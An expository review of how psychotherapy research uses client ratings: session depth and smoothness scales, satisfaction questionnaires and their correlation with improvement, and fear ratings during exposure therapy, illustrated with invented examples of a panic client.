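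The trials are also consistent with the correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome, because they make a different comparison. Small and colleagues compared women who received debriefing with women who did not, while the alliance studies mostly compare clients who are all in treatment. Debriefing could be useless on average even if the women who rated it "very helpful" did better than those who rated it "unhelpful", perhaps because they had been less distressed to begin with. Similarly, exposure could work well on average while the clients who like their therapist most gain the most from it. A therapist might then be able to use ratings to notice which of her clients are struggling, even if a health service could not use them to decide which treatment to buy.

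Duncan and Miller could add that debriefers never used ratings in the way they recommend. The Melbourne women gave their opinion once, months after a single session, too late for anyone to act on it. Duncan and Miller's system could identify a client who praised every session while her life got no better, but only because clients also report how their lives are going.

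## The view that depth and comfort must be rated separately

In the first two views, a session rating is one judgement, which a therapist should either trust or distrust. The psychologist William Stiles treated it as several. A client can find a session both valuable and unpleasant, and nobody can tell from a single number how much each feeling contributed. In 1980 he published the Session Evaluation Questionnaire, which records these judgements separately. It is now the most widely used measure of its kind. Sukhorukov and colleagues found it in 29 of the 60 publications they reviewed, and it exists in 18 languages.

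### How the questionnaire works

Each item is a pair of opposite adjectives with seven points between them. Under the words "This session was...", the client marks a point between "shallow" and "deep", for example. Rocco, Salcuni and Antonelli (2017), in *A pilot study of the Italian adaptation of the Session Evaluation Questionnaire*, list the pairs that make up the two main scales:

- Depth: worthless–valuable, shallow–deep, empty–full, weak–powerful, ordinary–special.
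- Smoothness: difficult–easy, tense–relaxed, unpleasant–pleasant, rough–smooth, uncomfortable–comfortable.

Each scale's score is the average of its five items, so it also runs from 1 to 7. The client then describes her mood under the words "Right now I feel...". Those answers give two more scales, positivity (e.g. happy rather than sad) and arousal (e.g. excited rather than calm).

Depth and smoothness are largely independent. *Evaluation and description in measures of psychotherapy session impact on clients* (Stiles, Reynolds and colleagues, 1994) reached this conclusion from 2,414 sessions with 218 clients. Rocco and colleagues got a similar result with an Italian version, which 111 students at a university clinic in Padua each used to rate two sessions. The correlation between the scales was 0.08, so a student who found a session smoother than most had about a 53% chance of also finding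 it deeper than most. Researchers have recovered the same two scales in Dutch, as *The impact of psychotherapy sessions* reports, and in German, according to *Treatment provision for adults with ADHD during the COVID-19 pandemic*, though the German version did not reproduce the arousal scale.

Part of this independence comes from how Stiles built the scales. He left the pair "bad–good" out of both because clients' answers to it reflected depth and smoothness together. When Rocco and colleagues added it to the depth scale, the correlation with smoothness rose to 0.13, still very low. The smoothness items also relate to depth in opposite directions. In Padua, students tended to give higher depth ratings to sessions they called difficult, but also to sessions they called comfortable. Hard work and discomfort in a session may therefore be different things, and a smoothness score mixes them.

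### Four sessions with the panic client

Suppose the panic client fills in the questionnaire after the bus ride. She marks 7 for valuable, 5 for deep, 6 for full, 7 for powerful and 6 for special, which gives a depth score of 6.2. On the other scale she marks 1 for easy, 1 for relaxed, 2 for pleasant, 3 for smooth and 2 for comfortable, which gives 1.8. The table compares that session with three others, all invented.

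| Session | Depth | Smoothness | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| She realises that her attacks began after her father's heart attack, and feels understood | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| She rides a crowded bus with her therapist | 6.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Her therapist assures her, for the fifth time, that her heart is healthy | 2.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Her therapist arrives late, forgets what she does for a living and argues with her about homework | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

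On a single scale, the bus ride and the fifth reassurance would look equally good. With separate ratings for depth and comfort, the therapist can see that the client found the bus ride hard but worthwhile and the reassurance pleasant but empty. She can also tell the bus ride from the session that was simply bad, although both were uncomfortable.

Therapists can ask about depth and comfort in two separate questions. On Northern Arizona University's *Session Rating Form* (2012), clients choose a number from 4 to 0 between "The session was smooth; I felt comfortable" and its opposite. They use a second 4-to-0 scale to rate whether the session was deep and got "to the heart of things".

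Some researchers measure depth and comfort separately but treat both as signs of quality. Sukhorukov and colleagues, in describing the questionnaire, characterize a high-quality session as powerful and valuable but also relaxed and comfortable. *The Role of Subjective Well‐Being in Therapist Responsiveness and Session Evaluation* likewise treats higher scores on every scale as more desirable, which would make the bus ride a flawed session.

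### Do depth and smoothness predict improvement?

The clearest support for this view would be a finding that deep sessions lead to improvement and smooth ones do not. Stiles and two colleagues tested whether either kind of session led to improvement in *Correlations of session evaluations with treatment outcome* (1990). Forty clients each had 16 sessions of brief therapy, and both client and therapist completed the questionnaire after every session. External raters also listened to recordings of half the sessions.

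Clients' own ratings did not show the correlations with improvement that the researchers expected. One of the two main therapists gave ratings that correlated strongly with clients' improvement on self-report questionnaires, but the other therapist's ratings did not. Among the external raters' scores, smoothness predicted improvement on some measures.

The study was too small to show that clients' ratings are uninformative. With 40 clients, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.28, as it is for the alliance, a study of this size would miss it more often than not. Each therapist treated only some of the 40, so the difference between therapists may be due to chance rather than to some of them judging sessions much better than others.

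Later evidence is sparse and does not favour depth. Rocco and colleagues cite a 2012 study of psychodynamic therapy by Pesale, Hilsenroth and Owen, in which patients' depth ratings were not significantly related to outcome. They overstate the study's other finding when they say that patients who gave higher smoothness ratings improved more, because the link between smoothness and symptoms only approached statistical significance in a sample of 73. Neither this study nor the 1990 study found that clients who rated their sessions as deeper improved more, and both contain a hint that smoother sessions went with better results.

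Depth does better as a predictor of satisfaction. In Padua, 80 of the students also rated the whole consultation when it ended, usually two sessions later. Their final satisfaction correlated at 0.39 with their ratings of depth (how powerful and valuable a session was) from the first two sessions, but did not correlate significantly with their ratings of smoothness (how comfortable it was). Rocco and colleagues did not compare the ratings with changes in symptoms.

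A client can also rate every session as deep while getting worse. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* describes L., a man with lifelong depression in his fourth course of therapy at a research clinic. He gave almost perfect depth scores after every session, and when the therapy ended he told an interviewer he had found it very helpful. His therapist's depth scores were lower, varied much more and did not correlate with L.'s. One case cannot show how common this is, but it shows that depth ratings can be as uninformative as any other kind when a client gives the same answer every week.

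The most recent evidence comes from John Robert Rilveria's *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* (August 2026), which followed 54 client–therapist pairs in Metro Manila over eight to ten sessions. Clients rated how helpful, valuable and effective each session was, which is close to depth, and then how severe their difficulties were. Average severity fell from 4.37 to 2.50 on a seven-point scale over the period, but within each client's therapy, session ratings were almost unrelated to severity (a correlation of 0.04) or to improvement since the previous session (0.07).

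These correlations are weak evidence against depth, because Rilveria measured severity and improvement with one question each and the ratings came from the same sitting. They would not capture a benefit that appeared three weeks after the session.

### Depth of experiencing

Some researchers use the word "depth" for something they observe in what the client says. On the Experiencing Scale, trained observers read or listen to a session and place each of the client's turns at one of seven stages. At stage 1 the speaker talks about outside events in a detached way. At stage 5 she defines a problem about her own feelings and explores it, and at stage 7 she reaches a broader understanding of herself. The panic client might say any of these things:

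- "The buses on that route are always late." (stage 1)
- "I got off after one stop, and I was annoyed with myself." (stage 3)
- "I keep wondering whether I'm afraid of dying or of people watching me panic." (stage 5)

Researchers then take the client's most common or highest stage in the session. Isgar (2024), in *The Role of Emotional Processing Across Psychological Therapies*, pooled 15 datasets and found that clients who reached deeper stages had better outcomes. The correlation was 0.33 for the most common stage (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.52) and 0.34 for the highest (0.24 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis found only a small link, which the wide interval around the first correlation does not rule out.

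This is better evidence than anything available for rated depth, partly because someone other than the client does the scoring, so the client's mood that day cannot raise both numbers. It does not show that exploring feelings causes improvement, because clients who are recovering may find it easier to talk about themselves. Isgar also found that clients in person-centred experiential therapy, which concentrates on feelings, reached deeper stages than clients in cognitive behavioural therapy, so a low score may reflect what the therapist asked the client to do.

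The two kinds of depth can easily differ. On the bus, the client might say little beyond where she wants to sit, which observers would rate at a low stage, and still call the session powerful. We can't tell from L.'s perfect scores what stage he reached.

Depth also has a third meaning. Mad in America's *Relational Depth in Psychotherapy Linked to Reductions in Depression and Anxiety* describes a British study of more than 1,000 clients, led by Gina Di Malta, in which rare moments of intense closeness between client and therapist predicted later falls in depression and anxiety. That finding concerns the relationship and, like Isgar's, does not test Stiles's depth scale.

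### When two ratings of one session agree

Many studies report large correlations between one rating of a session and another, which can make ratings look more informative than they are. The clearest example is a 2024 survey of 700 patients, which found a correlation of 0.74 between alliance and session ratings. Each patient answered every question online, in one sitting, about their most recent session. The session questions asked whether they were pleased to have attended and satisfied with the result, and whether the session was helpful, valuable and effective. The alliance questions included whether therapy gave them new ways of looking at their problem, and someone who strongly agrees with that is unlikely to rate the session as worthless.

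The survey did not measure whether anyone's symptoms had changed. The correlation could have been 0.74 if all 700 patients had recovered, or if none had. (The survey's puzzling figure of 30% for the variation explained is probably a slip, since its regression gives 58%.)

Other studies show the same overlap. *Session helpfulness and session evaluation in short-term counselling*, by Cummings, Barak and Hallberg, followed 11 client–counsellor pairs for eight sessions. Clients' ratings of depth and positivity together correlated at 0.76 with how helpful they found the session. Saunders (1999) found a high correlation between how 268 clients felt during a session and how good they thought it was. Stiles and colleagues concluded in 1994 that most questions about a session's impact, including whether it brought understanding or helped to solve a problem, largely measure whether the client thought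 well of it. Depth and smoothness are separate ways of thinking well of a session, but many other ratings measure nearly the same thing as one or the other.

Ratings can also predict later ratings without predicting recovery. In Rilveria's study, when a client rated the alliance higher than usual, she tended to rate the next session higher too (standardised coefficient 0.20). The same alliance rating did not reliably predict how severe she rated her difficulties after that next session (−0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.03). The study was small, and Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues found a slight effect on symptoms in a much larger analysis. Oddly, alliance and session ratings from the same sitting correlated at only 0.06 within clients in Manila, so the two do not always overlap as much as they did in the survey of 700.

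### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether depth predicts later change within a client, researchers could adapt the model that Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues used for the alliance. They would again express every score as a distance from the client's own average, and would enter depth and smoothness together:

symptoms before the next session = β₁ × depth after this session + β₂ × smoothness after this session + β₃ × symptoms before this session

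The three views imply different results. If favourable ratings of both depth and comfort are a good guide, β₁ and β₂ should both be negative, because symptoms should fall after sessions that the client rated highly on either. If comfort tends to mislead, β₂ should be positive. If depth is informative and comfort is not, β₁ should be negative and β₂ close to zero.

If the effect of depth were as small as the alliance's (0.065), the study would need roughly 1,850 pairs of consecutive sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if sessions from the same client resemble one another. Rilveria had 283 pairs for severity. Clients should also give their ratings in private. The guidance for Masaryk University's *Session Reactions Scale-3*, a newer questionnaire, says that clients rate a session more critically when the therapist is not there.

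The outcome measure should include something other than the client's opinion, such as how many bus journeys she made that week. Researchers should also check outcomes several weeks after a session, since a client may need time to use what she learned in a hard one.

Even a clear result would not prove causation, because something else could affect both the rating and the later symptoms, as with the alliance. To test causation, researchers could randomly assign a client to a demanding exercise in some weeks and an ordinary conversation in others, then compare what happens after each. This would test the exercise rather than the feeling of depth, but the exercise is what a therapist can plan.

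## Do satisfied clients improve more?

Stiles's questionnaire records what a client thinks of one session. To find out what she thinks of the whole treatment, services often use the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire, which American researchers published in 1979. Its eight questions include how far the service met her needs and whether she would recommend it to a friend. Each has four possible answers, worth 1 to 4 points, so the total runs from 8 to 32.

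Clients tend to answer all eight questions similarly. Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues (2022) found in *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8* that a single underlying factor explained 74% of the variation in answers. The total is therefore a consistent measure of general contentment, but a clinic can learn little from it about what a dissatisfied client disliked. The Norwegian version adds two open questions for this reason, and a third of patients answered at least one.

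Because the questions overlap, some researchers use only four of them, with a total from 4 to 16. Three cover the client's needs, her overall satisfaction and whether she would come back. The fourth is whether the service helped her deal with her problems more effectively, which is a question about outcome. That question makes up an eighth of the long version and a quarter of the short one, so both versions should correlate with improvement to some extent, whatever clients think of the service. The *Consumer Reports* score had the reverse problem, because it counted satisfaction as part of effectiveness.

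### Correlations from 1996 to 2023

In *Relationship of Satisfaction to Symptom Change, Follow-Up Adjustment, and Clinical Significance*, Pekarik and Wolff (1996) found almost no link between satisfaction and improvement among 152 adults at three urban community clinics. Clients rated their symptoms and their main problem at intake, ten weeks later and five months later, and rated their satisfaction at both follow-ups. By the clients' ratings, satisfaction was not significantly related to improvement, to how well they were doing afterwards, or to whether their improvement was clinically significant. It was only weakly related to therapists' ratings of improvement.

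If the link came mainly from clients' habits of answering, the client-rated measures should have shown it more clearly than the therapists' ratings did.

Other older results were mixed. *Patient Satisfaction, Use of Services, and One-Year Outcomes* (2001), a study of addiction treatment, cites research on psychiatric inpatients at a veterans' hospital, where more satisfied patients had improved more in symptoms, functioning and quality of life. It also cites a study of addiction treatment that found no link between satisfaction and outcomes at six months. *Patient Satisfaction With Outpatient Psychiatric Treatment* (Hasler, Moergeli and colleagues, 2004) cites a German-language article from 2000 that found a low correlation between satisfaction and outcome on a 90-item symptom checklist.

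Hasler and colleagues wrote to 161 former outpatients of a Zurich hospital 9 to 21 months after treatment, and 97 replied. The researchers had no symptom scores from before and after treatment, so they asked patients what therapy had helped them to do and which three changes had mattered most. Patients who named better coping with particular problems or symptoms were more satisfied (r = 0.33), and so were those who named changes in their relationships (r = 0.28). Patients who reported no change were less satisfied (r = −0.41), but there were only eight of them.

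The clearest evidence comes from a community clinic in Trondheim, Norway. Patients there filled in the PHQ-4, which has four questions about depression and anxiety over the past two weeks. Scores range from 0 to 12, and higher is worse. In the 2022 study of 338 patients, those who were more satisfied tended to have improved more, with a correlation of −0.355 between satisfaction and symptom change. The correlation is negative because Pedersen and colleagues subtracted the score before treatment from the score after it, so a patient who improved from 8 to 3 has a change of −5.

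Pedersen (2023) repeated the study with the four-item questionnaire and 467 later patients from the same clinic. Satisfaction correlated at 0.457 with symptom change and at 0.529 with how well patients functioned after treatment. The correlation with symptom change was positive this time because the researchers had recoded the scores so that any link between satisfaction and a good result would be positive.

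This last correlation, 0.529, means that more satisfied patients were less impaired after treatment, although the paper's abstract reports that they were more impaired. The researchers measured impairment with the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, on which patients rate from 0 to 8 how much their problem interferes with each of five areas of life, such as work and close relationships. A higher total means worse functioning, so without recoding, a positive correlation would mean that more satisfied patients were more impaired. But the researchers had predicted that satisfied patients would function better, and they coded the scores so that this result would be positive.

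### Is the link weak?

Pekarik and Wolff's results can fairly be called weak, but the Norwegian results are stronger. By Cohen's labels, 0.355 is a little above medium, 0.457 is just short of large, and 0.529 is large. All three exceed the correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome.

Even so, satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring improvement. By Dunlap's formula, a correlation of 0.457 means that about 65 of every 100 clients in the more satisfied half improve more than the median client, compared with 35 in the less satisfied half. A clinic that assumed all its more satisfied clients had improved more than the median would be wrong about roughly a third of them.

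The gap between the two Norwegian correlations with symptom change could be due to chance, or to the outcome question carrying twice as much weight in the short questionnaire. The conflict with Pekarik and Wolff is harder to attribute to chance. Even if only 80 of their 152 clients had completed the follow-ups, their study would have had about a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.355. Timing may partly explain the conflict, because Pekarik and Wolff followed clients up at fixed dates, while the Norwegian researchers asked about satisfaction when treatment ended. Patients in Trondheim also reported their satisfaction and final symptoms together, so a good or bad day could affect both. But Pekarik and Wolff's clients also rated both at the same follow-ups, and their study found no significant link.

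### What could distort the correlation

Researchers often worry that satisfaction scores bunch near the top. In Trondheim, 10.4% of patients reached the maximum score on the long version and 14.5% on the short one, just under the usual 15% warning threshold. Pedersen and colleagues cite 13% in a Dutch study and 20% in a Spanish one.

But bunching on this scale barely affects a correlation. Suppose satisfaction would follow a bell curve without a ceiling, and its true correlation with improvement is 0.40. If 20% of clients hit the maximum, the correlation falls only to about 0.38, and if half do, it falls to about 0.34. A ceiling can make a moderate correlation look somewhat smaller, but only an extreme ceiling would make it disappear.

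Missing answers could matter more. Both Norwegian studies left out patients who did not complete the final questionnaires, and patients who drop out of treatment are probably less likely to complete them. If those who dropped out were dissatisfied and had not improved, leaving them out makes average satisfaction look too high. It probably also makes the correlation look too low, because these patients would have had both low satisfaction and poor outcomes.

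Little is known about what clients who don't return questionnaires think. Hasler and colleagues telephoned 41 of the 64 people who had not returned theirs and found that they gave higher satisfaction scores than those who had. This might mean that unhappy clients are no less likely to reply. But people may be more polite to an interviewer than on paper, and the researchers considered the two methods too different to compare. A better solution is to get more people to reply. *Client Satisfaction at a University Outpatient Psychology Clinic* (Watson, 1993) describes a survey designed to collect honest opinions rather than grateful testimonials, which 40 of 48 clients answered.

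Gratitude and low expectations can also make clients satisfied even when treatment has changed little for them. For example, in *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, McGrath, El-Vecih and colleagues (2026) studied 337 people who used mental health and psychosocial services in north-west Syria during the war. The average satisfaction score was 27.5 out of 32. Of the 46 people with the lowest scores, 45 said they would come back.

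The interviewers asked people to explain their answers. One man said he left each session feeling that things were okay, "but after a while I return to how I was before". He would still go back because the counsellor was respectful, listened and did his best to help. Another man, who had OCD, had received only breathing exercises and advice, and would go back because he had no other option. The question about recommending the service was misleading in the other direction. Of the 41 people who would not recommend it, 34 gave the stigma of mental illness as their reason, and 32 of the 34 were women.

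These people had very little choice, so their answers may reveal little about clients in Trondheim or Zurich. Satisfaction in Syria was also more than gratitude for kindness. Among 115 people who also rated the alliance, it correlated more strongly with agreement on the tasks of therapy (0.53) than with the bond (0.29). McGrath and colleagues did not measure symptoms, so they could not test whether the more satisfied people had improved more.

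Gratitude could weaken or strengthen the correlation between satisfaction and improvement. If grateful clients give high satisfaction scores whether or not they have improved, the correlation will be weaker, but it will be stronger if they also play down their remaining symptoms to please the therapist. In the 2022 study, therapists could see their own patients' answers, and nobody knows how anonymous the patients felt.

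### Where a client starts

The simplest measure of change is the difference between two scores, but it doesn't account for how severe a client's symptoms were at the start. A client who starts with 3 points on the PHQ-4 can improve by at most 3, while one who starts with 11 can improve by 4 and still be very distressed.

Eckert (1986), in *Client-Perceived Therapist Positive Regard and Psychotherapy Outcome*, calls this simple difference *raw gain* and compares it with *residual gain*, which corrects it statistically. A common way to make the correction is to use the whole group's scores to predict where each client should end up, given where she started, and then to see whether she did better or worse than that:

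residual gain = predicted score after treatment − actual score after treatment

Suppose that in one clinic the predicted final score is 1 point plus half the starting score. One client goes from 3 to 1, a raw gain of 2. Her predicted final score was 2.5, so she did 1.5 points better than expected. Another client goes from 11 to 7, a raw gain of 4. Her predicted final score was 6.5, so she did half a point worse than expected. If the first client is more satisfied, satisfaction will seem to go with less improvement when measured by raw gain and more improvement when measured by residual gain.

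The Norwegian studies used raw gain, so their correlations might change with this correction. Satisfaction was more closely related to functioning at the end of treatment than to symptom change, which fits the idea that clients judge their final condition rather than their improvement. But functioning and symptoms were measured with different questionnaires, so the comparison is imperfect. Starting severity also does little to explain the 1996 result, since Pekarik and Wolff found no significant link between satisfaction and clients' own ratings of either their change or how they were doing afterwards.

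Satisfaction also varies with the type of problem. In Zurich, patients with disorders that tend to come in episodes, such as depression and anxiety, scored 9.8 out of 12 on a three-item version of the satisfaction questionnaire. Patients with more lasting conditions, such as eating and personality disorders, scored 7.9. One clinic's clients could therefore be less satisfied than another's because they have harder problems.

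### How a high average can hide failure

A ceiling on satisfaction scores is much more misleading when a clinic looks only at its average. In an invented clinic, 90 clients complete treatment and 60 of them improve. The 60 give an average satisfaction score of 29 out of 32. The other 30 give an average of 26 because they found their therapists kind and the appointments punctual. A client could reach 26 by choosing the second-best answer to six questions and the best answer to two. The clinic reports an overall average of 28. The table shows what would happen if the clinic's treatment got worse while each group's average stayed the same.

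| Clients who improved | Clients who did not improve | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 28.0 |
| 45 | 45 | 27.5 |
| 0 | 90 | 26.0 |

If the share of clients who do not improve rose from a third to a half, the average would fall by only half a point, which a manager could easily attribute to chance. If nobody improved, the clinic's average would still be higher than the Trondheim clinic's 23.7.

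Satisfaction and improvement are related in this clinic. If satisfaction scores within each group had a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation between satisfaction and having improved would be about 0.43, close to the higher Norwegian figure for symptom change. A correlation depends on differences between clients, so it can be moderate even when every group gives high scores.

The results would be worse if they included dropouts. Suppose that another 30 clients left early without improving and would have given the clinic an average satisfaction score of 20 if surveyed. Counting them would lower average satisfaction from 28 to 26 and raise the share of clients who did not improve from a third to a half.

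### Measured change and the client's own view

A researcher can ask a client at the end of treatment how much better she is, instead of comparing two scores. Eckert calls this *rated gain*. It can differ from a change score because she may misremember how she felt at the start, or because she cares about things the questionnaire leaves out. For example, a questionnaire with four questions about depression and anxiety would not show that she has made up with her sister.

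*Outcome of Psychiatric Treatment* (Hasler, Moergeli and Schnyder, 2004), a second report on the Zurich patients, points out that a client can be satisfied because she copes better with her symptoms, even if the symptoms have not changed. It adds that measured and perceived change may be correlated across a group without being connected in a particular person. When patients named their three most important changes, the most common were less fear (37%) and less depression (33%), so symptom questionnaires cover much of what clients care about. But satisfied patients differed most clearly from dissatisfied ones in naming changes in their relationships.

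People who trust clients' judgement see these differences as a reason to ask the client directly. Manthei (2015) quotes a Professor Murphy, who asks, "Who better to ask about the effectiveness of treatment than the client himself?" On this view, if a client says her life is much better but her score has barely moved, the questionnaire has probably missed something.

Sceptics reply that a patient who says therapy helped her may just be saying that she liked it. The Zurich patients were asked to complete the phrase "My therapy at the psychiatric outpatient clinic helped me to...", so they had to credit the therapy in order to report a change. Someone who felt better because of a new job might leave the item blank, and someone who was fond of her therapist might give the therapy too much credit. Manthei himself, in discussing how counsellors can evaluate their work, objects that people often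 wrongly present satisfaction survey results as measures of effectiveness.

Both sides have a point, and a therapist can learn from the disagreement between the two measures. Suppose the panic client says she is much better, but her symptom score has fallen by only one point. She may now be riding the bus to work every day with a pounding heart, which is real progress that the score mostly misses. Or she may feel better because she has arranged to work from home and no longer has to ride it. Her therapist can find out by asking how she got to the appointment.

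## Does fear during exposure sessions show whether treatment works?

Satisfaction questionnaires ask clients to look back on a treatment. In exposure therapy, clients also rate their fear during the session, often every few minutes. Researchers can then compare a client's fear during exposure with how she is doing weeks later.

Exposure therapists have used ratings like these in two opposite ways. One is to treat falling fear as the sign of a good session, which here would mean keeping the client on the bus until she calms down. The other is to assume that exposure works because it is frightening, which would mean trying to make the ride more frightening.

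### Three numbers from a fear record

The usual scale runs from 0 (no distress) to 100 (maximum distress), in what psychologists call subjective units of distress. No objective standard defines a 60, so one client's 60 may be another's 80. The ratings are more useful for tracking one client over time than for comparing different clients.

Suppose the panic client and her therapist take the same 40-minute bus ride on two Thursdays. On the first ride, her fear drops when some passengers get off, then rises again when the bus stops in a tunnel.

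| | Before boarding | On boarding | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ride | 45 | 70 | 85 | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Second ride | 40 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 30 |

Researchers calculate three quantities from a record like this:

- Initial fear is how frightened she is at the start: 70 on the first ride and 55 on the second. Some researchers instead take the peak of the first exercise and subtract the rating before it, which gives 85 − 45 = 40.
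- Within-session fear reduction is the peak minus the last rating: 85 − 80 = 5 on the first ride and 60 − 30 = 30 on the second.
- Between-session fear reduction is the first ride's peak minus the second's: 85 − 60 = 25.

Judged by within-session reduction, the first ride achieved almost nothing. Yet a week later the same bus frightened her much less.

Subtracting the last rating from the peak also leaves out the middle of the ride, when her fear fell by 25 points before rising again. In *Distress variability during exposure therapy and its relationship with PTSD symptom decline*, Kooistra, Hoeboer and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which patients recount a traumatic memory. A patient may calm down and learn something, then move on to a worse part of the memory and end the session as distressed as ever.

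A small drop in fear during a session can also mean that the client was not very afraid to begin with. Kooistra and colleagues studied 86 adults with PTSD after childhood abuse, who rated their distress every ten minutes. The average drop within a session shrank from about 25 points in the first exposure session to 15 in the last, while average PTSD symptom scores fell from 54 to 31 on an 80-point scale over the treatment. The drops probably shrank because recovering patients were less distressed when later sessions began.

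### Emotional processing theory

Therapists who wait for fear to fall are following a theory that the psychologists Edna Foa and Michael Kozak published in 1986. They described fear as a network in memory that links situations, bodily reactions and meanings. The panic client's network might link a crowded bus, a pounding heart, the urge to get off and the thought "I am having a heart attack". Encountering one of these tends to activate the rest.

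On this theory, treatment has to activate the network and then supply information that contradicts it. Foa and Kozak thought this information came mainly from the fall in fear during the session. If the client stays on the bus and her heart slows, she learns that panic passes without her escaping. They therefore expected successful treatment to show three signs: fear at the start of an exercise, a fall in fear before it ends, and less fear in later sessions.

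Richter, Hamm and colleagues (2026) explain in *Instructed increase in fear activation during exposure exercises does not enhance treatment* that Foa and her colleagues later revised the theory. In the revised version, a client needs evidence during the session that the feared event does not happen, but her fear does not have to fall. Foa and her colleagues also warned that too much fear might stop a client from taking in new information, because she cannot pay attention to it.

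### Inhibitory learning

The psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues proposed a different account in 2008 and developed it in 2014. They started from laboratory research on extinction, in which a person or animal learns that a signal no longer predicts something unpleasant. Extinction seems to leave the old association in place and add a new one ("I can ride a bus and nothing happens") that inhibits it.

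This would explain why fear so often comes back. *Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders* cites estimates that 19% to 62% of successfully treated patients have some return of fear. It adds that researchers have not consistently linked this return to how much fear fell during therapy.

In this account, a client learns from surprise. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner gave the standard formula in 1972, and a simplified version is:

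new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (what happened − old expectation)

A heart attack counts as 100 and no heart attack as 0. If the panic client boards thinking a heart attack is 60% likely, and her learning rate is 0.3, an uneventful ride lowers her expectation to 60 + 0.3 × (0 − 60) = 42%. A second uneventful ride lowers it to about 29%. If she had started at 10%, the first ride would have lowered it by only 3 percentage points.

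Therapists who follow Craske therefore choose exercises that the client expects to go badly. Craske and her colleagues think the old expectation survives, although the formula treats it as overwritten. They think it can return in a place where the client has not practised, which is one reason to vary the route.

### What each theory predicts about a session that ends in high fear

The panic client's fear had fallen only from 85 to 80 by the time she got off the first bus. Under Foa and Kozak's original theory, this small drop made the session a poor one, and the therapist should have kept her on the bus longer. Under the revised theory, the session may have been useful if she noticed that she didn't have a heart attack, but at 85 she may have been too frightened to notice much.

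Craske's theory gives the most reason to think the first ride helped. The client stayed very frightened for 40 minutes but did not have the heart attack she expected. She may also have learned that she can bear that much fear, and Craske and her colleagues think learning this could matter more than lowering the fear.

The revised theory and Craske's both predict less fear on later rides. Finding that a drop in fear between sessions is associated with recovery therefore doesn't show which theory is right.

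### Do clients improve more when their fear falls?

In a 1986 study that Richter and colleagues cite, Stanley Rachman and his colleagues found that exposure worked even when patients ended a session in high fear. Many later studies found no link between how much fear fell during a session and how well treatment worked. The evidence doesn't justify concluding, as some clinicians now do, that a drop in fear within a session predicts nothing.

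The best summary is *Emotional Processing Theory Put to Test* (Rupp, Doebler and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis of 21 studies. Patients whose fear fell more within or between sessions had better outcomes. Initial fear was not reliably related to outcome, although bodily measures of patients' reactions were more strongly linked to outcome than other measures.

| Quantity | Studies | People | Related to better outcome? |
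|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fear | 17 | 490 | Not reliably |
| Within-session reduction | 5 | 116 | Yes |
| Between-session reduction | 8 | 304 | Yes |

The result for within-session reduction comes from only 116 people, or about 23 per study. Studies that small would usually miss a real but moderate link, which helps explain why many single studies could find nothing while the pooled data show one. The pooled result is also provisional, because the total is small enough that one or two new studies could change it.

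Selective reporting affected the results for initial fear and between-session reduction, so the published correlations may not be typical of what researchers found. The link with between-session reduction is also less informative than it looks, because reducing fear is much of what the treatment is for. If the panic client's peak fear on the bus falls from 85 to 60, she has already become less afraid of buses, and a better score on a panic questionnaire partly measures the same improvement again.

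Rupp and colleagues conclude that their results fit emotional processing theory no better than they fit inhibitory learning or the simpler idea that patients test their beliefs against reality.

Most of this research compares different clients, but there is some evidence of a link within each client's treatment too. Kooistra and colleagues report that, in a 2022 analysis of PTSD led by Hoeboer, a larger reduction in a patient's distress within a session was followed by a fall in that patient's symptoms by the next session.

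In their own study, Kooistra and colleagues tested whether ups and downs in distress during a session help, as some followers of Craske's theory suggest. They measured these as the standard deviation of each session's distress ratings, which would be 9.6 for the panic client's first ride and 12.9 for her second. Patients whose distress varied more on average improved more. But the pattern again did not hold within a patient's own treatment, where a session with more variation than usual for that patient did not lead to fewer symptoms at the next.

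As with the alliance, even a link between falling fear and better outcomes within the same client does not prove cause. Researchers can test for cause by changing how far fear falls and seeing whether outcomes change too. *Public speaking anxiety decreases within repeated virtual reality training sessions* describes a PTSD study by van Minnen and Foa that compared 30 minutes of imagined exposure with 60. Within-session fear reduction differed between the groups, but between-session reduction was similar, and symptoms fell significantly in both.

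### The definition can change the answer

A 2018 study of children with OCD by Benito and colleagues shows that the link between falling fear and treatment outcome depends heavily on how researchers calculate the fall. They measured it in several ways over an average of four exposure sessions, according to the systematic review *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD*.

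In this study, the drop from peak fear to fear at the end of an exposure was not significantly linked to outcome. The number of exposures that ended with no fear did not predict outcome either. But children had significantly milder OCD after treatment if they had more drops in fear that happened while they were doing nothing to cope with it or reduce it.

This makes sense if it matters why fear drops. A boy afraid of germs may touch a door handle and slowly grow less afraid. Or he may touch it and calm down because his mother gives him the kind of reassurance that keeps OCD going. His fear ratings could fall from 80 to 30 either way, and his peak-minus-end score would be 50 in both cases.

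Other results in young people are mixed. The review describes a study by Kircanski and Peris in which the fall in distress over the first three exposure tasks did not predict how severe a young person's OCD was after treatment or three months later. Waters and colleagues studied children aged 7 to 12 with various anxiety disorders and found that those whose fear fell more within sessions improved more, with a medium effect size.

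### Aiming at fear or at expectations

Treanor and colleagues tested the two theories more directly in 2025. They randomly assigned 89 adults with social anxiety disorder or panic disorder to one of two nine-session exposure treatments. Several of the team, including Craske, describe the methods in *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues, 2026).

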